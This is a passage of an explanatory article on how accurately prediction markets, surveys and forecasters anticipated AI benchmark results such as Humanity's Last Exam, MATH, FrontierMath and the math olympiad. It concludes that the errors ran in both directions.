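A few dollars could move the price of the GPT contracts. In the trades that Struct lists from May, the largest of which was for $60, "yes" on a GPT score of at least 50% started at about 58 cents and dropped to 45. Then someone spent $2.22 on eight "no" shares at 28 cents each, which implied a price of 72 cents for "yes". Within about a day "yes" was at 32 cents, and it stayed between roughly 22 and 37 cents in the following days.

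Confusion over sources may have contributed to the early high prices. In May, LLM Stats, a directory of published scores, listed Mythos Preview at 64.7%, which is Anthropic's result with tools. It also listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2%, far above the 44.3% that Scale AI had measured for GPT-5.4 Pro. A trader who checked only the directory could have thought the 50% contract had already been won.

At the other extreme, by April the contract for a GPT score of at least 40% looked almost certain to resolve "Yes." "No" shares cost a tenth of a cent, according to Struct, and one trader bought 6,489 of them for $6.49. They would have been worth $6,489 if the leaderboard score had ended below 40%.

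### The ladder for the end of 2026

Kalshi's contracts on the best score of 2026 settle on the Center for AI Safety's page, so they don't depend on Scale AI's schedule. The May prices here are midpoints between bid and ask from Octagon:

| Score of at least | May 21 | Mid-August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.5¢ | 97¢ | +13.5 |
| 55% | 62.5¢ | 89¢ | +26.5 |
| 65% | 39.5¢ | 37¢ | −2.5 |

The summer's new models made traders much more confident of a score above 55% but no more confident of 65%. Traders may have become less confident of still higher scores. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* shows a price of 15 cents in July for a 75% contract that settles on the same page, compared with 19.5 cents on Kalshi in May. Orrery warns that this contract had less than $1,000 of liquidity, so a move of a few cents means little.

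The Center's page presumably hadn't shown a score of 50% by mid-August, two months after Anthropic reported 57.8% for Fable 5. Kalshi closes a contract early once the event has happened, and traders could still buy the 50% contract for 97 cents at that point.

By early December, different sources gave very different answers to the question of how high models had scored:

| Source | Best score | Highest contract that would pay |
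|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, all 2,500 questions | 54.8% | 50% |
| Artificial Analysis, text-only questions | 55.5% | 55% |
| Scale AI, HLE-Diamond | 60.6% | 60% |
| Anthropic, no tools (Fable 5.1) | 60.9% | 60% |
| Anthropic, with tools (Fable 5.2) | 74.2% | 70% |

The 60.6% figure from Scale Labs is for HLE-Diamond, which uses a different selection of questions, while the contracts are about the original exam. Readers could easily confuse the two scores because Scale Labs now features the Diamond results on its front page.

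The scores on the Center's page should be closest to those in the first two rows. Its score for Gemini 3 Pro was 0.8 points higher than Scale AI's. If the difference were the same for the current leader, its 54.8% would become 55.6% on the Center's page, and the 55% contract would pay. Good Judgment Open will check the same page on December 18, and its result would also move up a band, into the one its forecasters thought most likely in February.

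If the best score on the Center's page is near 55% at the end of the year, the median forecasts for 2026 will again have been too high, but by much less than in 2025. Good Judgment Open's median was 58.6% in February, and Kalshi's was 61.7% in May and 62.5% in August. They would have missed by about four to eight points, compared with 16 for Manifold's threshold market and 27 for the first Metaculus crowd. The 2026 forecasters had an advantage, because the best score was already 38.3% in February and they had a year of results to go on. A strong new entry before the deadline could still raise the best score to the level they forecast.

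The forecast that looks furthest off comes from Manifold's play-money market *Will AI achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark*. In early 2026, its seven traders put the chance of reaching 85% before 2027 at 61%. In May, Kalshi's price for the same score was between 6 and 7 cents, which implies a chance of about 6% to 7%.

Looser rules explain some of that gap. On Manifold, any credible published score counts, with no limit on computing power, and the market's description cites the result of OpenAI's web-browsing agent. But the rules also forbid "external assistance", which could exclude web search. Even if scores with tools count, Fable 5.2's 74.2% is almost 11 points short of 85% with less than four weeks left, and errors in the answer key may make 85% about the highest score possible.

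## How well have forecasters anticipated other AI test results?

Forecasters overestimated AI scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025, but they have more often underestimated scores on other tests. Their largest errors were in mathematics. In 2021, a crowd of professional forecasters predicted that the best score on a set of contest problems would be 12.7% by the following June, but it was 50.3%. Some later forecasts were much closer. In a survey of several hundred people, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was within a point of the actual score, though the survey's forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

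### MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 forecasts. His research group had released MATH, a set of school contest problems, and the best model could solve only 6.9% of them. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them for accuracy, predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other tests as of June 30 in each of the next four years.

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's predictions with the results. The forecast for MATH was 38 points too low. On MMLU, the crowd predicted 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. Models did somewhat better than predicted at recognising what happens in videos, but somewhat worse on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of classifying small images altered to fool them.

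Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3% on MATH, on the day the forecasts were due to be settled. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. The crowd's longer-term forecast would still have been too low. It had predicted just over 50% for June 2025, a score Minerva reached three years early.

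Hypermind's software limited how uncertain some forecasts could be, which may have made the crowd look more overconfident than it was. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached four years earlier.

Some forecasters did much better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports how Steinhardt's July 2022 predictions for June 2023 turned out. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had estimated that combining two methods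 already published would give 74.2%.

The rules for MATH excluded calculators and code. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a code interpreter, and a commenter asked whether that should count. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, replied that it shouldn't, because code makes many contest problems far easier. Counting it would have raised the record by almost 15 points.

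### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a larger exercise in 2022. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on many subjects. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including several about AI tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to be settled. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

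| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Many superforecasters at first missed Minerva's score of 50% on MATH, which came out at about the time their first-round forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% in 2024.

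The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This isn't strong support for using trend lines on AI tests, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the MATH test, a forecast of no change from the early 2022 record would have been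 7%.

### Olympiad gold

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

They staked credibility instead of money, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

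log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit,

which means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only log₂(92% / 84%), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that outcome. Christiano later added that a smaller adjustment would also be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored exactly at the threshold for gold. The olympiad's own markers certified Google DeepMind's result (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI hadn't entered the contest and had former medallists mark its model's proofs. OpenAI announced its score first, on July 19, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

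Yudkowsky won the bet despite giving gold only about a one in six chance. Christiano was right about problem 6, the hardest, which neither model solved. Before the contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* about overestimating the difficulty of tasks in a field one knows well. His first guess had been even lower, and he raised it within a week just by looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

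Other forecasters moved much closer over time. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes these median dates for the first AI gold medal:

| Forecast made | Median date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 years too late |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 years too late |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 years too late |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 year too late |

The dates probably come from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). If so, part of the error arises because the question required an open-source model, and the medal-winning models weren't open source. The question was still unresolved after the contest, with an estimate of August 2026.

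Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's olympiad result, was one of the more pessimistic forecasters. In 2021, as Steinhardt's student, he predicted that the best score on MATH, a much easier test than the olympiad, would be 30% by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Traders on prediction markets gave better odds, but their forecasts became less accurate as the contest approached. On May 25, 2025, according to Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, traders put the chance that an AI would win gold by the end of the year at 69%. Manifold's price for the same event was 58% on June 7 and 45% on July 12, a week before OpenAI's announcement. The squared error was 0.10 for the 69% forecast and 0.30 for the final 45%.

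Traders could test only released models. Users discussing Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* pointed out that leading models had scored under 5% on the proofs in that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 then reached about 25%. Neither score was a sign that gold was close. OpenAI's medal-winning model used techniques so new that they surprised many people inside the company.

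One commenter there said the price was about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold, but the contracts weren't equivalent. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a Polymarket contract with about $1 million in trading that named two prize competitions as its only resolution sources. In the last trades listed there, "yes" cost a tenth of a cent. That price was reasonable if neither competition had awarded its prize, regardless of what OpenAI's and Google's models had scored.

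The result was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. A slightly harder problem 3 could have left both models below the threshold and made Christiano's forecast look good.

An AI also won gold in programming earlier than expected. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus users about the informatics olympiad. They predicted November 28, 2025, but the question resolved as February 3, 2025, almost ten months earlier.

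### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict test scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for five tests. The last column shows how often a forecaster's 80% range, meant to contain the result four times out of five, did contain it:

| Test | Median forecast | Result | Error | Ranges that held |
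|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70.0% |

On RE-Bench, human experts score 1. On average, 81% of results fell within the forecasters' ranges, so those forecasters had a good sense of how uncertain they were. But only about a third of respondents gave a range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

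The Cybench forecasts were low partly because some forecasters expected companies to hide high scores, which could suggest that a model was dangerous. They were predicting what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate overall, but earlier and later forecasts erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the test, up from 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of the later ones was about 10% above it. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted to o3, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. OpenAI's figure was also a misleading starting point, because Epoch AI's measurements determined the final result, and its own tests put o3 closer to 19%.

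AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on January 25 and can't be scored until the year ends. AI Futures Project, a group that expects rapid progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that two of its staff came 10th and 16th out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Each one's worst forecast overestimated progress, on SWE-bench for the first and on RE-Bench for the second.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a regular survey of specialists, superforecasters and the public, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In late 2025, the median specialist predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

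The score reached its predicted 2030 level about five years early, but the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), while the 14% forecast amounts to about two. With so few problems, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score is about 24 percentage points. One reader added that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. The specialists were probably too pessimistic, but it is uncertain by how much.

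The panel made a similar forecast in spring 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures length by how long a task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were those that take an expert 1.5 hours. Specialists predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters predicted 3.5 and the public predicted 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours on May 8. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

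Superforecasters may even have underestimated AI in their own field. ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems predict future events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI probably tied with superforecasters later that year. The 2028 forecast isn't wrong yet, because it was about AI beating the benchmark, not matching it.

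### Would a trend line have done better?

HLE has forecasts from both trend lines and prediction markets. For 2025, a straight-line extrapolation and Manifold's traders were about equally wrong. For 2026, Kalshi's traders look closer so far, because the best official score is still below the forecast from Kalshi's prices, and the trend lines drawn in May all gave even higher forecasts.

Extrapolating a straight line from past scores can fail badly on a new test. At the end of 2024, FrontierMath had only two record scores, 2% and about 25%, set roughly a month apart. A straight line through them passes 100% by April 2025. The AI Digest respondents had no market to consult, but they knew that a large jump seldom repeats every month. They forecast 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right.

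The same problem affects ARC-AGI-2, where the forecast depends on which system's score we use. Extending a line from o3's 3% in May 2025 through Claude Opus 4.5's 37.6% at the end of 2025 gives a forecast of about 67% for the end of June 2026. Using the 54% scored by Poetiq's system, which was built on Gemini 3 Pro, instead of Opus 4.5's score gives about 98%. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, between the two forecasts. On ARC-AGI-3, extending a line through the flat early scores would have given a completely wrong forecast.

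Straight trend lines are easy to draw once the outcome is known. For a fair comparison, forecasters would need to publish their rule for drawing the line before the result, as traders publish a price. In the few cases available, crowds have predicted results at least as well as straight lines, mainly because people can ignore a trend that makes no sense.

### Did Claude Fable 5 beat predictions by 25 points?

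Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, reportedly beating optimistic predictions for mid-2026 by about 25 points. The predictions would therefore have been near 63%, which would have seemed optimistic earlier in the year, when GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 38% of Tier 4.

But that score is from the corrected test, and errors in the old Tier 4 could have limited even a perfect model to 62%. Someone who forecast 63% on the old version might have been predicting roughly the highest possible score, and the extra 25 points could come from the corrected answer key. We can't call the forecast an underestimate without knowing who made it, when, and for which version of the test.

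Some forecasters did not underestimate AI performance on FrontierMath. Metaculus asked whether an AI would score above 85% on the benchmark before 2026. The question drew 293 forecasters and resolved no. Fable 5 passed 85% on Tier 4 less than six months after the deadline, though on the corrected problems.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

No. The table sorts the main cases, calling a forecast "too slow" when AI improved faster than predicted and "too fast" when it improved more slowly:

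| Forecast | Made | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH and MMLU in 2022 | 2021 | 38 and 11 points too low | Too slow |
| 2022 tournament, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 2022 | Gave the results a 7% to 44% chance | Too slow |
| Median dates for olympiad gold | 2021–24 | 1 to 18 years too late | Too slow |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Late 2025 | At least 19 points too low | Too slow |
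| Steinhardt and Metaculus, MATH and MMLU in 2023 | 2022 | Results near the middle of Steinhardt's range | About right |
| AI Digest, five tests in 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 20 points too low to 7 too high | About right overall |
| Crowds, HLE in 2025 | 2025 | 10 to 27 points too high | Too fast |
| Crowds, HLE in 2026 (provisional) | Feb–Aug 2026 | 4 to 8 points too high | Too fast |

Long-range forecasts have the worst record. Forecasts of the olympiad date were off by 18 years in 2021 and by one year in 2024, and two predictions for several years ahead, on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, came true early. Forecasts for a year or less ahead have missed in both directions and can also be far off. One by Hypermind, for less than a year ahead, was off by 38 points.

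Who makes the forecast matters less. Specialists beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, but the specialists on the later panel were far too pessimistic about programming. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. But half of all respondents held that view, so the whole group expected faster progress than most people would, which may explain why its medians weren't lower. Enthusiasm can also make forecasts too high, as it probably did on HLE.

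The largest errors came on tests where models still scored very low. The MATH score was 6.9%, and the best models had solved one of LiveCodeBench Pro's 15 hard problems, so forecasters had little evidence of how scores would rise. HLE scores also started low, but the crowds overestimated how high they would go. Low starting scores therefore seem to make large errors more likely, in either direction.

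The rules for settling a question can also bias the result. Steinhardt's questions counted the highest credible score anyone had reported, which favours high outcomes. The HLE markets mostly relied on official pages, which tend to show lower scores because they lag behind the companies' announcements. If Google's own score for Deep Think had counted, every crowd's error on HLE in 2025 would have been 3.5 points smaller.

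People also don't choose forecasting questions at random. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had picked the olympiad because it was where the two disagreed most, so Christiano was more likely to be wrong on it than on most questions. Early reviews of long-range forecasts will also find too many underestimates, because a record score can only rise. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can know that it was too high until 2030 has passed.

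The eight rows also provide less evidence than eight independent forecasts would, because many of them depend on the same events. One set of olympiad results settled Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, the markets and the tournament question. Minerva affected several MATH forecasts, and one strong new model can raise scores on all five AI Digest tests.

Excluding the two rows where forecasts were about right, forecasts were too slow in four of the remaining six. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least four of six would be too slow 34% of the time. If the two rows on MATH and MMLU count as one case, and the two on HLE as another, forecasts were too slow in three cases and too fast in one. At least three of four would be too slow by chance 31% of the time.
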